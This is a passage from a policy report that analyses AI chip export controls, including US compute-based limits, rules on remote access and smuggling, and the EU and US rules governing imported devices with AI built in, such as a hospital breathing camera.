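| Jetson AGX Thor, a newer module for robots | about 4,100 | Outside, because it is not sold for data centres |
| RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China | about 4,750 | Outside |
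| RTX 5090, the standard gaming card | about 6,700 | Controlled |
| H100 and H200, data-centre chips | about 15,800 | Controlled |

The 2023 rule was less strict on gaming cards above the limit than on server chips. An exporter could notify the bureau of a sale to China and ship the cards if the bureau did not object. Nvidia nevertheless designed the RTX 5090 D to stay just under the limit.

Modules for robots and drones can still come under other rules, such as the American sanctions on Russia, which also cover ordinary electronics. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin module in a Russian attack drone. A drone needs only one such module, so neither a limit on fast chips nor one on large quantities would have applied.

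A per-chip limit also doesn't stop buyers from purchasing more of the slower chips. Nvidia built the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, so seven of them have roughly the same TPP as one H100. The H20 is better at running trained models than its TPP suggests, because its memory is faster than the H100's. The US government began requiring a licence to export it to China in April 2025.

A limit on the total computing power of an order deals with the first of these problems. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants for an export licence add up the TPP of every chip in the order. Seven slow chips then count for about as much as one fast one, although the total still doesn't include memory.

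### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to apply such totals to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country. It sorted countries into tiers, with few restrictions for close allies and national quotas for most others.

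The rule had a generous exception for small orders. Each final recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The recipient had to sign a certificate, and according to JD Supra, the exporter had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more.

The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, so even at its most ambitious, American export policy did not restrict downloaded models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights in any way.

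The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. The rescission removed the country tiers, the exception for small orders, a similar exception for companies from allied countries and a scheme for approving trusted data centres. It also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission left in place an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

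### Renting instead of buying

While Washington argued over the Diffusion Rule, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical sales. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.)

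Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies remote access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

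Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 reach the limit. Unless the bureau raises the limit, the number of chips a data centre can rent to these companies without a licence will fall with each faster generation.

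TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't restrict how long a customer may run the chips. Running at half their peak speed, as the European Commission assumes, 760 H100s perform about 3.2 × 10^24 operations in a hundred days. They would train the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier sections in about three weeks and a model like Kimi K2.5 in six months. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take ten months. The limit therefore makes frontier training impractically slow but still allows a Chinese company to train a strong open model.

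### Splitting the rental

The limit of 12 million TPP covers "linked data centers", even if the link is only digital, so an operator can't avoid it by putting 400 chips in each of two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The customer may be freer to split its work, because the limit applies to a data centre or linked group, not to everything one customer rents. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It is not the main user of any operator, and no operator has other customers from the restricted countries. Each operator provides about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the company has 3,500 chips in total. With low-communication training such as DiLoCo, it could in principle use them all to train one model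 and pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks, ignoring lost efficiency.

The definition seems to describe data centres that operate as one pool, though the bureau might argue that the company's training software links the five sites. An operator that knows only its own customers also couldn't tell that the other operators were involved. This is the kind of compute structuring described in the previous section, and preventing it would require counting each customer's total computing power across cloud companies.

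Lawyers also differ over whether the limit applies to each company separately or to all companies from the restricted countries combined. Holland & Knight write of access for "companies" from those countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on access for a single company. An operator with twenty Chinese customers using 50 H100s each would be far below the limit if it applies to each company, but over it if their use is combined. Until the bureau clarifies this, a cautious operator will add up the computing power used by all its customers from the restricted countries.

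The rule has one exemption based on what the chips are used for. Operators may exceed 12 million TPP without a licence if they submit a report to the bureau and provide the computing power exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users. Online shops and social networks benefit most. The same chips could train a language model, so an inspector checking the exemption would have to examine what the chips are running.

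### Checking the customers of customers

A supplier has to find out whom the data centre serves. It must obtain information about the centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight write that if the centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) instead calls the refusal a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. Either way, a supplier who ships the chips without an answer takes a serious legal risk.

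A licence may also be needed when a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need information about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts serving enough Chinese companies to pass the limit, its owner or operator needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came into force have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to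 future exports.

The bureau's power to do all this is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the bureau's earlier advice that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. A court that took the older view could leave the licences for shipping chips in place but weaken the control over what foreign owners do with chips they already have.

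The Bureau of Industry and Security's older rule restricted chips sent abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China, such as a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in another country. The bureau now maintains that this phrase always covered chips in other companies' data centres if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about past deals contestable. Nvidia seems to be acting cautiously. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in November the company told data centres to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies.

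### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries subject to such a requirement at about 45, up from about 40.

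American companies and their subsidiaries in these five countries don't need the licence if someone reports the shipments each month. Katten says the recipient must do this, while Morrison Foerster says the supplier must. A Malaysian university that orders eight H100s needs a licence unless another exception applies. The Diffusion Rule would have let it order two hundred times as many without one, so the new rule is stricter for small local buyers than the one it replaced.

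The United Arab Emirates gets better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but the bureau presumes it will approve them. No licence is needed if the recipient and all the users are on a list of approved companies. The difference reflects relations between governments more than technical risk, since an H100 has the same capabilities in Abu Dhabi as in São Paulo.

### Selling the H200 to China

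In January 2026, ten months before it restricted rentals, the Trump administration made it easier to sell some of the same chips to China directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced automatic refusal of licence applications with case-by-case review for some chips. PRIA's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that a chip must fall below limits on both arithmetic (a TPP of 21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but a B200 is too fast.

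An exporter has to show that American customers have enough supply and that the sale won't use factory capacity they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires that the recipient have adequate security and that the chip's performance be tested independently in the United States. These conditions protect American buyers and keep the fastest chips out of China, but they don't require the Chinese buyer to test the models it trains.

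Following the same logic, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200, with exemptions for American data centres and several other domestic uses. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds after an investigation. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists semiconductors among the goods investigated. Under the testing condition, a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it goes to a Chinese customer, so the government collects a share of the price. The tariff makes these chips more expensive but doesn't control who uses them.

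### What an importing country can find out

Customs is the obvious place for an importing country to start. An import declaration identifies the importer and gives the goods' value, origin and tariff code. But the international tariff codes are too broad to identify AI chips. One code for processors covers both an H100 and the controller in a washing machine, and AI servers share a heading with ordinary computers. A government that wants to count AI chips has to ask importers for the model and quantity.

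Customs records also cover only the chips' arrival, not where they are a year later, who rents them or what they run. The government has to get that information from data centres. It has some leverage over their operators, who need permits for land, water and a large connection to the electricity grid. It could make regular reports on chips and customers a condition of those permits.

Malaysia appears to be moving in this direction. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The report doesn't give a start date, a minimum size or a penalty, so the requirement is best treated as an announced plan. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country.

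Comparing chip imports with power use would be a good way to check for missing chips. Ten thousand H100s, each rated at 700 watts, draw 7 megawatts at full load. If a data centre has declared that many but its meter never goes above 2 megawatts, most of the chips are idle, not yet installed or somewhere else. An inspector would then have a good reason to visit.

The same figures would do little to enforce the American limit on rentals. The 760 H100s that reach that limit draw about half a megawatt, which is easy to miss in a data centre that uses 50 megawatts. Power use also looks the same whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer. EU energy rules have a similar gap. They require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not which chips they have or who uses them.

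Customer checks under American law produce records for suppliers and the US government, but the regulator in an importing country has no automatic right to see them. The Vanguard USA says that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. An importing government therefore has a strong reason to check whether chips have gone to China, but much less reason to check what its own companies do with them.

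### The evidence on smuggling

Prosecutions provide the strongest evidence that controlled chips reach China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, or seven times the number needed to reach the new limit on rentals. Prosecutors can count only the shipments they find, so cases like this give a minimum for the total.

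Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as H100s, they would be six times what a developer needs to reach 10^26 operations in a hundred days, though they are probably spread among many buyers. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

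Trade figures and reports of chips being found are harder to interpret. Smuggling could explain the rise in imports to South-East Asia, but so could the rental business, which many companies thought was legal. Tom's Hardware mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, but doesn't explain how they got there. If the data centre was outside China, the chips may have been rented rather than smuggled.

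The November rule mainly affects rentals and may increase smuggling by making it harder to rent legally. Its customer checks will expose some front companies, but a check before delivery can't show that a server stayed where the buyer promised to put it. Proposals for location verification, such as the Chip Security Act, are meant to address this problem. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes earlier guidance that exporters should look for signs of diversion and should not deliberately avoid learning about it, an approach that depends on the honesty of people who profit from the sale.

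### Can export controls replace AI regulation?

Export controls now cover more of the world's AI hardware than any AI law does, which makes them an appealing alternative. They also have an advantage over training thresholds, because they can stop a customer from getting the chips before any training begins. If a developer in a restricted country wants 20,000 H100s for a frontier model, it has to get a licence, smuggle the chips or split its work among many companies that rent out computing power, and each option is slow or risky.

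However, this power depends on who the user is. A French company with 23,000 H100s could train a model with 10^26 operations in a hundred days and comply with the November rule, as long as it wasn't working for anyone in the restricted countries. The rule doesn't require it to test the model, secure the weights or report an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the purpose of American chip controls as restricting China's access to the technology and its ability to make advanced chips. That purpose doesn't include preventing dangerous mistakes by companies in friendly countries.

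The gap is widest for people with only a few chips. The Malaysian university's eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the limit on rentals. In a year, they could perform 1.2 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model just above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. They could also fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on several dozen novels' worth of text in about two minutes, for example to remove its safeguards. Once the university has its licence, the November rule addresses such training or fine-tuning only if the university does it for a company from a restricted country.

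These controls have even less effect on someone who runs a downloaded model on a gaming card, because models cross borders freely and the person may already own the computer. Chinese developers have also kept publishing strong models during four years of chip controls. Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3, so limiting Chinese companies' chips does not keep their models out of other countries.

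Export policy also changes too often to replace a safety law. Within two years, the US government announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, allowed H200 sales to China and then restricted chip rentals in other countries. Officials can grant or refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade negotiation. Developers that have to plan safety testing years ahead can't base their plans on such rules.

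The customer checks could still help AI regulators. A cloud company that complies with the November rule should know who owns its large customers and how much computing power they use. An inspector would need this information, among other things, to verify a developer's reported training compute. The checks are currently about ownership, and regulators outside the United States would need an agreement with Washington or a law of their own to get the results.

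## Imported devices with AI built in

Product law depends on what a finished device is for and who sells it, whereas training thresholds and export controls depend on counting computing power. A company that sells a medical monitor in the EU has to show that the monitor is safe for its purpose, whether the model inside took 10^20 or 10^26 operations to train. Firms that import and resell the monitor have duties too, so officials can usually find someone in the EU to question even if the manufacturer is outside it.

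Suppose a company outside the EU makes a bedside camera that measures patients' breathing from their chest movements and alerts a nurse if a patient stops breathing. The camera contains an American chip and an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that can answer questions about images. An EU firm imports the camera, a distributor fine-tunes the model on its own footage, and a clinic installs the modified camera.

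### How purpose decides the rules

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including some of the hospital software described earlier. A system can qualify in two ways, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is to be intended for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or emotion recognition, with some exceptions.

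The same camera, with the same chip and model, can therefore be in very different positions.

| What the manufacturer sells the camera for | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Counting people in a waiting room | Not high-risk |
| Inferring visitors' emotions | High-risk under Annex III |
| Measuring patients' breathing | High-risk, because medical-device law requires an outside assessment |
| Stopping a factory machine when someone gets too close | Mostly left to machinery law |

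The last row comes from this summer's amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, which also narrowed the first route. AI that only adds convenience, improves performance or checks quality is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A product that needs an outside assessment only because of radio interference doesn't qualify either, so the camera's Wi-Fi can't make it high-risk.

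The weak point is that the manufacturer defines the device's purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That definition is central to the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to a separate note by Osborne Clarke. Arthur Cox adds that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its purpose matches nothing listed there. A manufacturer could therefore sell a "general monitoring camera" and leave hospitals to discover that it can measure breathing. Advertising the camera to hospital wards would undermine that description, but a customer's recommendation on a forum would not.

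General models make this problem worse. An older camera could do only the task its maker had trained it for, but if a camera runs a general model, a nurse can give it a new task by typing a sentence.

### The manufacturer, the representative, the importer and the distributor

The breathing camera's manufacturer is its provider under the AI Act because it sells the system under its own name. It therefore has to get the camera through the outside assessment and do the usual risk management and documentation required of a provider. The companies that made the chip and the model don't take on these duties just by supplying those components.

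As with models, a provider outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Under the European Commission's *Article 22*, the representative checks that the provider has completed the documents and the assessment, keeps the papers for ten years and gives them to the authorities on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, a representative is required because someone established in the EU should always be able to supply this information.

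If a manufacturer doesn't appoint a representative and fails to correct the omission, the authorities must restrict or ban the system, and they can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Friedl, 2025). A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, so the ban is probably the more useful threat. Representatives can be fined too.

An importer is a person or firm in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of someone outside it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23* sets out what the importer must check before the first sale:

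1. The manufacturer has carried out the right assessment and written the technical documentation.
2. The camera has a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules, along with the formal declaration and instructions.
3. The manufacturer has appointed a representative.

The importer puts its name and address on the camera or its packaging and keeps the key documents for ten years. If the importer has enough reason to think that the camera breaks the rules or that its documents are false, it can't sell the camera until someone fixes the problem. If the camera presents a risk, the importer also has to warn the manufacturer, the representative and the authorities.

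A distributor has fewer things to check than an importer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 24 Obligations of Distributors*, the distributor checks the CE mark, the declaration of conformity, the instructions and the names of the firms before it in the supply chain. If it later has reason to believe that a camera it sold doesn't comply, it must correct or recall the camera or make sure that someone else does. A firm that is both importer and distributor has both sets of duties.

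Nearly all of this is checking documents. Neither the importer nor the distributor has to test whether the camera works on a sleeping patient. The distributor also acts only on information it already has, so it has little reason to look for complaints. The chain does provide a local firm with an address and a warehouse, where an inspector can stop sales.

### The new dates and the one-camera exception

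*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postpones these duties, like the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for products such as the breathing camera. Until then, the camera must still comply with medical-device law, which already places similar duties on importers and distributors.

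The exemption for high-risk systems already on the market applies to types and models, not individual units. If the manufacturer lawfully sells a single breathing camera in the EU in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without the AI Act's high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Foreign manufacturers therefore have a good reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, even if a newer model would be safer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a public hospital's camera would lose the exemption then, while a private clinic's could keep it.

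The Commission may also narrow the duties before they apply. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where product laws already give equal protection and the AI Act's requirements can be limited. The provisions it can limit include those on representatives, importers and distributors.

### When a seller becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, user or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An importer that sells the breathing camera under its own brand is therefore the provider even if it never changes the software, although a contract can divide the obligations differently.

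A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the purpose. Suppose the distributor tunes the camera's model on 10 million tokens of footage. This takes about 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or eight minutes on one H100, far too little to count under the one-third rule. But if the manufacturer hadn't planned for the tuning, and it made the camera worse at detecting shallow breathing, the distributor would become the provider and need a new assessment.

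The test has an advantage over a compute threshold because it depends on the effect of a change, not its size. But it is harder to apply, because the distributor has to measure the camera's accuracy before and after tuning to find out which rules it must follow. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change often. In June, it reported that the Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

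Once the distributor becomes the provider, the manufacturer stops being the provider of that system. It must still share its documentation, explain known failures and give the distributor access for testing, and the Omnibus added fines for refusing. However, the manufacturer owes no help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. If the distributor had started from the waiting-room camera, such a statement in the manual could have left the distributor to do the medical assessment without the manufacturer's help.

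The Act also requires the provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the Act requires the camera's manufacturer to have an agreement with the developer of a model it downloaded without contacting anyone. The developer has little to gain from signing one, and a standard open-source licence doesn't include information about known failures. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, but these will help only if both sides want a contract.

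### Who pays if the camera fails

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives importers a financial reason to care about more than documents. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Software and AI systems count as products whether they run on a device or in the cloud, according to the copy of the directive on Lexaris. The directive applies from 9 December 2026, according to 24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)* (2026). Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules.

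If the unmodified camera missed a dangerous pause in a patient's breathing, the patient could claim compensation from the manufacturer. If a faulty chip caused the defect, the chip's manufacturer could also be liable. According to Conventus Law, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim from the importer and the manufacturer's representative, and then from a fulfilment company, which stores, packs and ships goods for others. If the patient can't identify any of these firms and the retailer doesn't name one within a month of being asked, the patient can claim from the retailer, according to Retail Insight Network.

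If the distributor's tuning counts as a substantial modification, the distributor could be treated as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, this applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A small distributor could therefore become liable for a patient's death by doing eight minutes of tuning.

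It is less clear whether the developer of the open-weight model would be liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that published the model would probably not be liable, and the camera's manufacturer would be liable for the model's faults. A company that releases weights to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to that exclusion. It might argue that a file of weights is mere information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. This argument seems unconvincing because the camera runs the file, but the courts will have to decide.

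Liability has limits as a safety rule. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the clinic couldn't use it to recover its own losses. A patient's family may also never learn that the camera failed to raise an alarm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses, but this only helps if someone already suspects the camera.

### Security updates and the Cyber Resilience Act

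The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, but it excludes medical devices, which have their own security requirements, so it applies to the waiting-room camera but not the breathing camera. Manufacturers must assess security risks, check the components they use (including open-source ones) and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

This law requires importers to make checks much like those in the AI Act. An importer must also tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability it learns of, and it takes on the manufacturer's duties if it sells the camera under its own name or substantially modifies it. If a chip or software component is on the EU market as a separate product, its maker has a manufacturer's duties for it. The camera's manufacturer must report any flaw it finds in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component.

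Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. Some devices also come under the AI Act, and the Omnibus clarifies that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also meets the AI Act's security requirements.

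If a manufacturer goes out of business, the importer has to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the users. But the importer may be unable to write an update for software it has never seen, so the cameras will probably keep running with whatever flaws they have.

### Buying direct or adapting the camera in-house

Suppose the clinic skips both firms and orders the breathing camera from the manufacturer's foreign website. The manufacturer is selling directly into the EU, so it still has a provider's duties and still needs a representative. But there is no distributor, and no importer because the clinic isn't supplying the camera to anyone else, so nobody makes the checks required of those two parties. If the manufacturer also fails to appoint a representative, the clinic, as the camera's deployer, is the only party in the EU with any duties.

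Compensation is also less certain when a camera arrives by post from a manufacturer with no representative. The patient may have nobody in the EU to claim from under the liability directive, because the definitions on EUR-Lex exclude postal and parcel services. EUbusiness describes the directive as ensuring that victims can always find a responsible firm in the EU, including for products from online platforms, which is true if the camera passes through a fulfilment company's European warehouse. A marketplace is liable if it acts as an importer, representative, fulfilment company or retailer. Otherwise the patient might have to sue the clinic under national law and prove that it was negligent.

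A clinic that tunes the camera itself can become its provider under Article 25, just as a distributor can. However, medical-device law lets health institutions make or modify devices for their own patients without an outside assessment if, among other conditions, the market offers no suitable equivalent. Under this part of the AI Act, a device is high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, so a camera that the clinic adapts under the exemption may not be high-risk. It would then face the lightest AI rules even though nobody outside the clinic had tested the adapted version.

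| How the camera reaches the patient | Provider under the AI Act | Others in the EU who must check it | Whom a harmed patient could claim from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer and distributor sell it unchanged | Foreign manufacturer | Representative, importer, distributor | Manufacturer, importer or representative |
| The distributor substantially modifies it | Distributor | Nobody else checks the change, apart from the outside assessor | Distributor, and the manufacturer for its own defects |
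| The clinic buys it from a foreign website | Foreign manufacturer | Representative, if there is one | Manufacturer or representative, or perhaps a fulfilment company |
| The clinic substantially modifies it | Clinic, unless the in-house exemption applies | Possibly nobody | Probably the clinic, and the manufacturer for its own defects |

### American rules based on origin

The EU would treat the breathing camera the same way whether it came from Canada or China. The United States, by contrast, bans some connected devices because of who made them or where they were made.

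The Bureau of Industry and Security's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, covers cars and other light vehicles. It bans connectivity and automated-driving software from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. In model year 2030, it extends the ban to hardware that connects a vehicle to outside networks. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars with these systems in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build the cars there.

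The rule applies to individual components. From 2030 it bars a German car with a Chinese modem, but it may allow the same car with a Chinese camera for automated driving, because it covers the driving software and not the sensors. The rule also exempts open-source software whose human-readable source code is fully available. Downloadable model weights are not human-readable source code, so a carmaker that built its driving system on an open-weight Chinese model couldn't count on the exemption.

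The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most devices that transmit radio signals before anyone can sell them in the United States, keeps a list of equipment it considers a security risk. In November 2022 it stopped approving new equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and restricted approvals for Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese camera makers. The restriction on cameras covers uses such as public safety and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the policy but found that the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, which included anything connected to sixteen sectors, among them health care, was too broad.

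In October 2025 the FCC voted to refuse approval to devices that contain radio modules from listed companies, whoever makes the finished device. In December it extended the list to new drones and their critical components made in any foreign country, not just China. Models it had already approved stayed legal.

These rules are easier to enforce than the EU's because an official needs to check who made a part, not whether a model detects shallow breathing. They suit threats such as spying through a camera or switching off cars remotely, because a supplier can change a device with an update the day after it passes a test. But they don't cover whether the AI works. An American breathing camera that misses half of all emergencies would satisfy every rule in this part, as would an unlisted Chinese company's camera with a badly tuned model.

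A device's origin is also becoming harder to define. The camera in the example has a foreign case, an American chip that was probably made in Taiwan, and a model whose weights may come from China through a European distributor. A ban on radio modules covers none of those parts.

### AI on phones imported into China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures contain no compute threshold and no exemption for models that run on a device.

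A foreign company that sells phones in China with a built-in assistant is therefore probably covered even if the model never contacts a server. Foreign phone makers' behavior supports this reading. Samsung used Baidu's model for AI features on the Chinese version of its Galaxy S24 in 2024, and Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI in iPhones for the Chinese market. In a 2024 technical document, a Chinese standards committee told companies building on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the authorities, which is much easier with a domestic partner.

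The rules apply less clearly to a phone that a traveller brings home or a model that its owner installs. The measures exclude organisations that don't offer a service to the public in China, and a private person running a model for their own use isn't offering one. The authorities can order technical action, such as blocking a website, against foreign services that break the rules, but blocking doesn't affect a model that works offline.

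### Countries that import nearly all their devices

Many small or poor countries import almost all their AI devices and have few people who could test one. They have good reasons to want AI that runs on the device. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and a rural clinic with an unreliable connection can't depend on a model in another country's data centre. Running the model on the device also lets the clinic keep patients' images in the building and avoid a fee for each request, and a foreign company or government can't cut off a model that needs no server.

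One example is software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which the World Health Organization has recommended since 2021 for screening people aged 15 and over. Some versions run offline on a laptop beside a portable X-ray machine, in places with no radiologist.

When the complete model is on the device, even a weak regulator can check that it hasn't changed since it was tested. An official can record a digital fingerprint of the weights file on the day of the test and check later that each clinic has the same file. This is an advantage over cloud AI, whose provider can change the model without telling anyone. But an offline device doesn't report its own failures or receive repairs, so a bad version can stay in use for years.

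The cheapest option is for a health ministry to accept devices already approved by the EU, the United States or another large regulator. Small countries do this for medicines to avoid repeating expensive work. For AI devices, the ministry needs to know what the certificate covers. A CE mark from early 2028 on a camera that monitors breathing might show compliance with medical-device law but not with the AI Act's high-risk rules. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so the mark may mean only that the company approved its own product. The certificate also applies only to a particular version and purpose, and an exporter could ship a different version to a country that doesn't check.

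A foreign test may not fit local patients either, and an EU certificate cannot supply the right alarm level for the tuberculosis software. The World Health Organization advises programmes to set that level locally, because it depends on who they are screening and which version they use.

Public procurement can fill part of the gap. Where the state runs most clinics, it is the largest buyer, and it can write requirements into a contract without passing a law. It could withhold part of the price until the camera passes a trial on local patients, require several years of updates, forbid changes to the model without approval, and require a firm inside the country to take responsibility for the device. These terms would not bind private clinics, and a manufacturer might not change its terms for a buyer of forty cameras. Countries that buy together have more influence, and the Stop TB Partnership's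 Global Drug Facility already pools orders for tuberculosis medicines and diagnostics.

Sharing tests across a region helps with the shortage of cases, which money alone doesn't solve. Suppose a camera detects 90% of dangerous pauses in breathing. A country that tests it on 30 recorded pauses gets a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so it can hardly tell a good camera from a mediocre one. If ten countries contribute 30 recorded pauses each, the margin falls to about 3.4 points. The pooled result could still hide a failure in one country, for example because its wards are darker or more crowded, so each country would also need to look at its own 30 cases.

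A country with only a few officials could sensibly accept foreign certificates for low-risk devices and reserve regional testing for devices that could injure someone. It could also easily copy the EU's rule that every imported high-risk device must carry the name and address of a local firm, since an inspector can check this by reading the label.

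## Proposals to register, locate and limit chips

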